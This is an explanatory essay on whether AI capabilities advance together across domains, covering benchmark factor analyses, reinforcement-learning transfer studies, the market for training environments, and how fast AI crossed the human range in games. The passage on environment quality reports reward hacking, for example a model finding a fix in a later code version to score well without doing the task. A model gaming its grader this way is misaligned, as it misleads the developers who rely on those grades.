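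Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which includes the effect of size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. In this model, the dominant factor split into three main factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. He concluded that the original general factor was best explained as a proxy for size.

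That conclusion goes further than Kearns's results support. When he used the S-shaped curve without including size, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. Changing how he scaled the scores therefore seems to have broken up the general factor, and including size added very little. All three factors also still rose with size.

Kearns's predictions also suggest that something besides size links a model's scores across tasks. He left out one task at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining tasks or from size alone. Size alone gave the worst predictions for the highest-scoring models on all 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 1.16 for his own method. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. A model's scores on other tasks therefore predict its score on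 the left-out task much better than its number of weights does. The reason could be a shared ability, or it could be that some models of a given size had more or better training data.

Testing for a shared ability would require a large group of models with similar release dates and training compute, not just similar numbers of weights. Developers would need to train these models on deliberately different mixtures of text. Otherwise, legal and coding skill might rise together only because every developer used the same proportions. The tests should be hard enough to separate the best models and differ in format as well as subject. Nobody has published such a study, and most developers don't disclose enough about their training data for anyone to do one with existing models.

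Even if a general factor remained after all these controls, it would only be a correlation. Showing that one skill improves another requires experiments that change the training, such as those with code, which found only modest transfer. The general factor in current studies therefore probably reflects some transfer and a larger effect from better-funded, more recent training runs that improve many separate skills at once.

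### Uneven abilities behind a general factor

Models can share a strong general factor and still be far better at some skills than others. In the invented table, dividing every biology score by ten would leave the correlation at 0.8 and the first component at 90%, because the method rescales each benchmark. Model E would then score 80 in law and 7 in biology. A general factor means that models that do better than other models in one subject tend to do so in another, but it doesn't measure how good any of them are compared with people.

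In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues measured those levels directly. They proposed in 2025 that artificial general intelligence should mean matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
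| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten scores rose and none fell, which fits the claim that models improve at many skills at the same time. But the gains ranged from 1 point in general knowledge to 7 in reasoning. GPT-5 reached the maximum in mathematics while scoring zero for storing long-term memories, such as remembering what a user told it last month.

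The total weights all ten abilities equally. Different weights could make GPT-5 look much closer to a person or much further away, but they wouldn't change its pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Factor analysis can miss the most extreme weaknesses, because if every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance and the test can't contribute to any factor.

Some later models were still uneven in a similar way. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it has already ruled out. Working from memory with pictures of the boxes, people scored 0.878 out of 1 on the hard version. Several models scored close to zero, although they could see a full record of their earlier moves. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when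 the researchers added a text description with no new information about the boxes.

Another test asks for the missing item in a pattern. People solved about 81% of the picture puzzles but only 43–44% of the text versions, while models tended to do better with text. The human comparison is rough because only nine people took the text version and the figure for pictures comes from an earlier study. But if models only had less of the same general ability as people, it would be hard to explain why they tended to do better on the format that people found harder.

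Yet the ten models' average scores on these unfamiliar psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, even though the models as a group did unusually poorly on pictures. A new model that scores higher on the general factor may therefore improve at both text and pictures but reach human level in text much earlier.

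## Reinforcement learning after pretraining and whether its gains spread

After pretraining on text written by people, a model can be trained further by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from whether a program marks its answers right or wrong. The general models that overtook the median Codeforces contestant had all been trained this way. Developers choose the tasks, so if the gains don't spread beyond those tasks, progress across domains should become less simultaneous than it was under pretraining alone.

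### How the training works

Here is a problem adapted from the 2024 AIME, a US maths contest. A town has 900 residents. Of these, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade and all 900 own a bag of sweets. If 437 residents own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, how many own all four? The answer is 73.

Training on a problem like this has four steps:

1. The training program gives the model the problem.
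2. The model writes several solutions, say eight. It picks each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
3. A checking program compares the final number in each solution with 73 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the successful solutions more probable and the failed ones less probable.

A popular method called GRPO has the model write several solutions to the same problem, then compares their rewards to set how much each solution adjusts the model. A solution with reward r has the "advantage" (r − m) / s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the solutions to that problem.

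A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

The problems therefore have to be hard, but the model must sometimes solve them. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell them training tasks. Several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one correct answer is 15% in eight attempts and 73% in 64.

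Developers applied reinforcement learning to maths and programming first, largely because a program can easily check the answers. For other subjects, they often need a language model to judge the answers. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a set of about 92,000 training problems in six domains, and used a small language model to mark the science answers. They filtered the science problems more strictly because the data and the marking were less reliable, and 11% got through the last filter, compared with 46% of the maths problems.

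AlphaZero also learned from its own attempts, and the rules of the game determined who had won. But it could start from random play, because even a game of Go between two players moving at random ends with a winner. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never solve a maths problem, so there would be almost no successes to reinforce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that pretraining gets around this by making sensible attempts likely, but may also keep the model from exploring anything very different.

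AlphaZero also played against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. A fixed set of maths problems, by contrast, gets too easy as the model improves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, which would require someone to keep supplying harder ones.

### Which domains gain from training elsewhere

To test transfer, Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then measured its performance in all six domains. Maths, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from a different domain. Logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (such as predicting a program's output without running it) improved mainly when the model had trained on that domain. The patterns were similar for base models with 7 billion and 32 billion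 weights.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. Qwen2.5 was probably pretrained on a lot of maths, code and science, so training on almost any reasoning task could bring out what it had already learned. They didn't measure how much text from each domain it was pretrained on, though, and the difficulty of the tests could explain some of the pattern. Even within maths and programming, training on other domains helped much less on hard tests than on easy ones, and some of the logic and simulation tests were the hardest of all.

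Training mainly on maths can produce a very lopsided model. Open-Reasoner-Zero, from another team, and Guru-32B both started from the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5. Open-Reasoner-Zero focused on maths, while Guru-32B trained on all six domains:

| Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Guru-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 47.5 | 34.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 22.0 | 29.3 |
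| HiTab (tables) | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 0.5 | 45.2 |

In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues about who lives next to whom to work out the full arrangement. The test gives partial credit, so a score of 0.5 may mean that Open-Reasoner-Zero often failed to put its answer in the required form. But it also did much worse on tables, where the format can't fully explain the low score.

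Training in one domain can make a model worse in another. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model on hard maths problems instead of a range of difficulties, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval's short programming problems fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Mixing domains seems to avoid most of this harm. A model trained on 3,000 problems from each of the six domains did about as well in each domain as a model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better.

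Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, got a more optimistic result from training on maths alone. They started with the base model of Qwen3-14B and trained it in two ways on the same maths problems. One version learned by reinforcement, and the other learned to imitate correct solutions from a stronger model. Each figure below is an average over four tests:

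| Tests | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on maths seems to have helped everywhere, but some of the base model's scores are suspiciously low. About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7 and both trained versions scored above 65. Without that test, the average rises from 36.6 to 46.2. The base model, Qwen3-14B, also scored 10.0 on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test on which GPT-3 scored over 80 in 2020, though on a different measure. Qwen3-14B presumably understood the passages but didn't give its answers in the form the test required. So some of the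 apparent transfer is probably just practice at giving a clear final answer.

The evidence of harm from imitation is stronger. The score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after imitation but was 70.0 after reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 existing models. A plausible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model practises on solutions it wrote itself, so its weights don't have to change as much. The probabilities of connectives such as "but" and "so" shifted most, and imitation also shifted those of many words unrelated to the task.

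Some of the more recent evidence on the strongest models comes from companies with something to sell. A founder of one such company told Barber and Denain that maths tasks don't transfer to other skills as well as some alternatives. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, describes a test of seven frontier models on 88 tasks from simulated company acquisitions. The best average score was 51%, and the models often left out required changes or relied on outdated information. Halluminate, which ran the test, sells training for finance work, so it benefits when models do badly. Shao gives no score for human professionals. Still, the result suggests that years of progress in maths and programming haven't been enough to make models reliable at this kind of work.

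### Whether the training adds ability

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it might only make the model use the good ideas it already has more often. If it only does the second, it can't improve a model much in a domain where pretraining supplied few good ideas.

Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. Its average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only A.

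They found this pattern in practice. Here are the results for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on competition maths problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training | Correct with one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more accurate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could ever solve. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues saw similar results in programming and in maths problems with pictures.

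With hundreds of attempts, the base model might guess the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems that the models had solved. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. In one of these solutions, to the problem about the 900 residents, it first got a negative number of people, identified this as impossible, went wrong again and then reached 73. The base model could therefore already check its work and start again, which people often credit to reinforcement learning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

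Learning from a stronger model did extend what the base model could do. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. Huan and colleagues found that imitation damaged other skills, but the two studies measured different things. Imitation can teach a model new methods for maths and still make it worse at conversation.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on more varied tasks and got mixed results. On AIME, their 7-billion-weight model fell behind its base model with more than 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but their 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead throughout. On zebra puzzles, both trained models solved problems that their base models couldn't. Cheng and colleagues also found that making the trained model's choices more random recovered some of the lost variety. Yue and colleagues had tried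 this too, but the base model still did better in their tests.

The dispute has continued into 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* took the opposite position from Yue and colleagues. It is hard to settle using ordinary models because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the base model was trained on, which makes it hard to tell whether a skill is new.

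### A controlled experiment

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this difficulty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by creating all the training text themselves. They pretrained small models (100 million weights) on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems that took two to ten operations to solve. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

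On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single attempt but not over 128 attempts, which matches Yue and colleagues' result. On longer problems, it extended what the models could solve by up to 42%, as long as the training problems were slightly too hard for the base model. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations worked best and also helped with problems of 15 to 20. The model had little to learn from problems it had already mastered, and it solved very long ones too rarely for there to be much success to reinforce.

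This largely reconciles the two sides. Yue and colleagues mostly tested maths and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies that found new abilities tended to use unfamiliar puzzles. But the models here were tiny and had never been trained on ordinary text, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible without showing how often it occurs in frontier models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a skill learned in one setting would carry over to another, such as from problems about animals in a zoo to problems about teachers in a school. The models had practised problems of every length in the first setting but only the simplest problems in the second, and the researchers varied how many of these they saw. Reinforcement learning couldn't extend the skill to the second setting when it made up none or 0.1% of pretraining, but at 1% the models learned to solve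 even 20-operation problems there.

This suggests that reinforcement learning can make up for a domain's small share of the pretraining data, but not for its absence from the data. The 1% threshold probably doesn't apply to larger models, because 1% of this small run was only 100 million tokens. In a run of 36 trillion tokens, the size of Qwen3's, a domain with a 0.01% share has 3.6 billion. If the number of tokens matters more than the share, a frontier model may already have the basics of nearly every profession that people write about.

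The difference between adding ability and making existing ability reliable also matters less for long tasks. As with long programs, small gains at each step compound. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy per step raises the success rate on a 100-step task from almost zero to 37%, so the model can now do a task it almost never could before, even though training taught it no new kind of step. Such gains can therefore be large in practice, even if Yue and colleagues are right, as they probably are, that much of the gain on standard maths tests came from abilities the base model already had.

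### The market in training environments

Developers have begun to pay for reinforcement learning on particular jobs. If the gains from this training spread freely, they could train on maths and programming and expect accounting to improve too. They buy "environments", which are simulated workplaces for a model to act in, along with tasks and programs that grade the results. In an example from Barber and Denain, the model has to build a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference answer.

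The interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a high-quality copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter.

Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the prices above, that would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks if none of it went on the environments themselves. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic, apparently the largest buyer, was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year, and expects that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even a fivefold increase would leave it below $500 million. Wing VC isn't neutral, because it invests in this market. Dina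 (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, lists it among the backers of a company that builds environments.

Companies that sell reinforcement learning environments have grown quickly. Shao reports that Halluminate, which has nine employees, claims mid-eight-figure annualised revenue and counts four of the top five closed-source US developers as customers. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that investors valued Fleet, a two-year-old environment seller, at $750 million. Scale AI, a much larger data supplier, said in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved environments.

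Mercor, which hires professionals to produce and check training data, is larger still. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports a claim by Mercor's chief executive that annualised revenue had reached $2 billion, double what it was four months earlier. But 60–70% of what Mercor bills goes to the contractors, and the revenue figure covers all kinds of expert data. In July 2026, Mercor agreed to buy Deeptune, which makes simulated workplaces.

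These sums are large for a new industry but small next to the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. They also cite an estimate that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computation, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. If a new domain needed 3,000 tasks, the number Cheng and colleagues used for each of their domains, the tasks would cost $0.6 million to $6 million and the computation about $7 million. A frontier model might need many times more, but cost alone is unlikely to cause a long delay in training models for a valuable profession.

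Quality is a more serious constraint. Interviewees repeatedly complained about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high grade without doing the task. In a programming environment, for example, it might find the fix in a later version of the code. Preventing this takes many rounds of corrections to the grader, and skilled people have to oversee the work. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that his company's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training.

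This is a return to domain-specific effort, but AlphaGo and AlphaCode were separate systems, whereas practice in finance and programming now goes into the same model. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can train on several domains together with little interference. The order in which AI reaches human level in different professions may therefore depend increasingly on what developers pay for. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers favour work that is valuable and easy to measure, such as filing reports and updating customer records. Work with no clear measure of success could fall behind even if pretraining covers it well.

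### How much now comes from each stage

Outsiders can't say how the computation for current frontier models divides between pretraining and later training. Barber and Denain report that developers have been spending more on reinforcement learning, but don't give its share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes the growing contribution of post-training to recent improvements, but this doesn't show how much of the computation post-training uses. A developer could use most of its computation for pretraining even if most of a model's advantage over its predecessor comes from reinforcement learning.

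The boundary between pretraining and reinforcement learning is also becoming less clear. Many developers now add "mid-training", in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a narrower selection of text that is closer to the tasks used later in reinforcement learning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, with the same amount of computation. Barber and Denain add that developers use successful attempts from reinforcement learning environments as text for mid-training. A model might therefore learn to use a spreadsheet by predicting text that another model produced while training in a simulated office.

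Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish the computation used at each stage, the number of training tasks in each profession, or the results of training on some professions but not others. Even the companies that sell environments often don't know whether their customers use them for reinforcement learning or for imitation. OpenAI published exam scores for the base version of GPT-4, so we can say that most of its exam skill came from pretraining. Scores for the base version of a 2026 model, on professional tasks as well as exams, would show how much of the model's breadth still comes from general text and how much comes from training for particular jobs.

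## What sets the speed of crossing the human range, in games and in language models

Chess programs took about 50 years to get from beginner level to the level of the best human player. On the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, OpenAI's language models went from slightly better than guessing to better than the average student in about three years. General pretraining might explain the difference, but so might larger budgets or a test that covers less of the human range than a chess rating does.

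### The record for single skills

AI Impacts (2020) estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in skills for which developers had built separate systems:

| Skill | Beginner level | Top level | Traversal time | Main cause of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 50 years | Faster computers and better search |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years | Deep neural networks combined with search |
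| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | over 30 years | Search, with a hand-tuned formula for judging positions |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about 20 years | Deep reinforcement learning |
| ImageNet | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | 3 years | Deep neural networks on graphics chips |

In ImageNet, a program has five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to.

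The starting dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on a published graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) uses informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) has little evidence beyond a 1956 program that reportedly raised IBM's share price by fifteen points when shareholders saw it.

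The end dates depend on what counts as reaching the top. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player. AI Impacts uses 2006 as the end date, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. Using Deep Blue's win instead would shorten the time to cross the human range to 40 years.

For StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, the endpoint in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) is the 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Many observers thought even this result was unfair, complaining that AlphaStar could control the game faster and more accurately than any person (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*).

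AI crossed the human range unusually quickly on ImageNet, partly because the range there is narrow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) uses the median error rate of five people who tried the task, 19%, as the beginner level. The top level is the 5.1% error rate of one person who had practised on a few hundred images. People don't train for years to label photographs, so the gap between a beginner and the best human is much smaller than in chess. Progress in image recognition was slower where the human experts had years of training. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, automated diagnosis of this eye disease started just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it.

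The time it takes to cross the human range also depends on how hard people try. Game Developer describes years of StarCraft competitions in which programs improved but stayed far below professionals. DeepMind announced in 2016 that it would work on the game, and AlphaStar beat a professional two years later. Most of the 20 years had passed before a large laboratory seriously tried.

### What computing power bought

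*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, while computing power grew by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go. Steady improvement therefore required exponential growth in computing power.

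Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings. This figure probably overstates the effect of computing power, because programmers were improving their methods over the same period. Thompson and colleagues themselves report that a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested versions of the program Stockfish against each other with different amounts of thinking time. It attributes only 30–50% of recent progress to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

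Cheaper chips were already a shared cause of progress across different fields. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 49% to 94% of the improvement in five fields, including weather forecasting and oil exploration. But each field had to pay for its own computing and write its own programs. *Mastering Games with AI* describes how Chinook, the draughts champion of 1994, judged positions using features that people had designed, and those features would have been useless for predicting the weather.

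### AlphaZero as an intermediate case

Earlier chess programs depended on thousands of rules that strong players had worked out by hand. With AlphaZero, DeepMind's researchers no longer had to design a new method for each game. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *AlphaZero* (2018) used the same method for all three games, but training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. In Go, AlphaZero needed 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, though the preliminary paper had reported eight. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well, so a fourth game would have needed another full training run.

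AlphaZero also suggests that AI may cross the human range quickly in skills that developers take up late. If nobody had written a chess program before 2017, AlphaZero would have crossed the whole range within hours, and progress in computer chess would look like a sudden jump. Before language models, few developers had tried to build a system that could take a whole law or biology exam, so some of the rapid progress on these exams may reflect how late AI started on them.

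### A simple model of traversal time

Traversal time is the width of the human range divided by the rate of progress:

T = W / r

In chess, the human range runs from 800 (a beginner) to 2882 (the highest human rating), a span of 2,082 points. At 37.6 points a year, crossing it would take about 55 years, close to AI Impacts' figure of 49.

To compare fields that have no common rating, we can measure width in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Let Wᵢ be the number of tenfold increases in effective compute that take AI from beginner level to the level of the best human in domain i. When each domain has its own systems,

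Tᵢ = Wᵢ / gᵢ

where gᵢ is the number of tenfold increases that the domain gets each year. This depends on the domain's own budget, methods and researchers. Under general pretraining, all domains use the same training runs, so gᵢ becomes a single rate g:

Tᵢ = Wᵢ / g

The domains still differ in width and starting point. If domain i needs Bᵢ tenfold increases from today's models to reach beginner level, it gets there in Bᵢ / g years.

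Here is an example with invented widths. In the third column, the domains progress separately, at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 tenfold increases a year:

| Domain | Width, in tenfold increases | Separate rates | Shared rate of 0.2 | Shared rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 3 | 6 years | 15 years | 3 years |
| Law | 4 | 20 years | 20 years | 4 years |
| Literary translation | 6 | 60 years | 30 years | 6 years |

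The longest traversal time is ten times the shortest with separate rates, but only twice the shortest with either shared rate. At a shared rate of 0.2, however, AI crosses the human range in chemistry more slowly than it did with separate chemistry systems. Progress can therefore be simultaneous at a slow rate as well as a fast one.

The formula doesn't account for domains with little training text, which gain less from each larger run, or for the extra training developers have given some domains since 2024. A shared rate would contribute to the general factor in models' test scores, but so would other things. It's safer to treat g as the part of progress that domains have in common, with each domain moving somewhat faster or slower.

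### METR's comparison of domains

In July 2025, METR tested whether domains improve at similar rates, using published scores on nine benchmarks. It fitted a curve for the probability p that a model completes a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β log₂(t/h)))

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how much harder tasks become as they get longer. METR used a β of about 0.6 when it had only an overall score. A model with a one-hour horizon then has a 65% chance of completing a half-hour task, a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task. For multiple-choice tests, METR also allowed for guessing.

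Programming, maths contests and science questions all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

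The results for computer use are consistent with improvement at the same rate as programming from a lower starting point. If time horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap corresponds to a lag of about 23 months, and METR described computer use as about two years behind. METR's estimate comes from the same data, so this agreement is not independent evidence of a shared rate. A better test would be whether, by early 2027, computer use reaches the horizons that programming had in March 2025.

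The computer-use horizon might get there sooner if one fixable weakness causes most of the gap. In OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, more than 75% of the failures that its developers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so more accurate clicking could lengthen the horizon suddenly. But METR found similarly short horizons on WebArena, where a model can read the structure of a web page as text, so clicking probably isn't the whole problem.

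The human times behind these horizons are often guesses. For one programming benchmark, METR's researcher used the time similar problems had taken him while practising for job interviews. For Tesla, METR counted an hour without the driver having to take over as success on an hour-long task. It warned that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead. OSWorld was the only benchmark with a short horizon for which METR had a usable trend, so we can't tell whether weak domains usually catch up.

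The choice of benchmarks may also make progress look more uniform than it is. Researchers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and easy to score, and developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning. METR noted that the benchmarks contain almost none of the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

Later measurements don't settle the matter. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR repeated the figure of 40 to 100 times for computer use and added that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR estimated the software horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a slightly later model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. That central estimate is more than 100 times the coffee horizon, but the two horizons belong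 to different models and the software estimate is very uncertain.

METR's newer test suite has more long tasks, but it still consists mostly of software tasks. METR (2026) reports that people had completed only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, so the times for the rest are estimates. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It hasn't published an updated comparison across domains, so it's unclear whether computer use has closed any of the gap with software.

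### How domains share the cost of training

When each domain needs its own system, someone has to think that domain is worth the money. Suppose a good system for reading medieval land deeds would cost $50 million to develop and earn only $5 million, so nobody would build it. A general training run that costs $1 billion may still be worthwhile because of what it earns from programming, customer service and everything else. If land deeds and the scholarship about them make up 0.01% of the tokens, training on them uses about $100,000 of the run's budget, and the model gets better at reading land deeds even if nobody at the company was trying to improve that skill.

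More generally, suppose domain i is worth Vᵢ to a developer and a system built only for that domain would cost Cᵢ. Building that system makes sense only when Vᵢ is greater than Cᵢ. A general run that costs C makes sense when V₁ + V₂ + … is greater than C, so a domain can benefit from the run even if it contributes almost nothing to that sum.

This matters more because progress requires exponentially more computing power. Thompson and colleagues worried that improvement in many fields would become unaffordable as chip prices fell more slowly. A chess company needs ten times the computing power to gain another 242 rating points, and chess players can pay only a limited amount for it. A developer of general models can pay for its next tenfold increase with revenue from every field.

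General pretraining also reduces the number of specialists needed to build a system for a given field. Chinook's developers had to know draughts, while a language model can learn from what experts have already written. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score for translating into Bhojpuri is probably an example, since few companies would have paid for a system that translated only into that language.

General pretraining improves skills in many fields at once, but each field still needs some work of its own. Someone has to connect a model to a hospital's records or check whether it reads land deeds correctly. If further progress requires reinforcement learning on land deeds, someone also has to write the tasks, and developers may again neglect the fields they neglected before general pretraining.

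### Domains outside the shared run

A larger training run can't supply text that nobody has written. If only a few people know a craft and they teach it by demonstration, a model may learn the craft's vocabulary and little else.

Driving shows that progress can be slow when a domain depends mainly on its own data. Web text describes the rules of the road, but a car also has to judge distances from camera images and react in time. On METR's measure, Tesla's system improves by 0.6 doublings a year and the faster domains by three, so the ratio between them grows about fivefold every year. The formula can fit this only if driving has its own rate. The measure also overstates how useful such a system is in practice, since it requires only a 50% chance of finishing a journey without help, and nobody would use a car that unreliable.

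Until recently, robotics looked much the same. Developers trained separate control programs for particular tasks and robots, and these often failed when the surroundings or instructions changed. But *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper from the group Grid Robotics, reports rapid progress after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Within weeks, general models had matched or beaten task-specific programs on many robotics benchmarks. In one early evaluation, GPT-6 Astra did so without fine-tuning for the tasks.

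That is good evidence that robot planning now improves along with the other skills of general models. If someone asks for a red cup, a general model can work out where to look, call a program that grasps the cup, check a camera image to see whether the grasp succeeded, and try another angle if it didn't. But other software still controls the robot's balance and exact joint movements, because a large language model is too slow to do this in real time. These controllers often learn from simulations or recorded human movement. A robot's planning may therefore improve with each new general model while its movement control improves at a separate rate.

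The benchmark results also don't show where robots fall in the human range, because they compare AI systems with one another. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* warns that tests of GPT-6 Astra differed in how much task information they provided and how many actions they allowed. Physical work also involves difficulties that writing code doesn't, such as mechanical limits and mistakes that can't be undone.

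### Whether pretraining made traversal faster

Comparing 50 years for chess with three for the bar exam exaggerates the effect of pretraining, partly because the bar exam covers a narrower range. Going from slightly better than guessing to the average student is more like going from a beginner at chess (rated 800) to an average player (1500) than to a world champion. At the historical rate of 37.6 points a year, those 700 points take about 19 years.

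Resources also grew much faster for language models. The computing power of chess programs rose by 38% a year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years. Between GPT-3 and Qwen3, training data alone grew about 2.6-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.4 years. If the computing power of chess programs had grown that fast, and each tenfold increase had still added 242 points, the programs would have gone from 800 to 1500 in about seven years.

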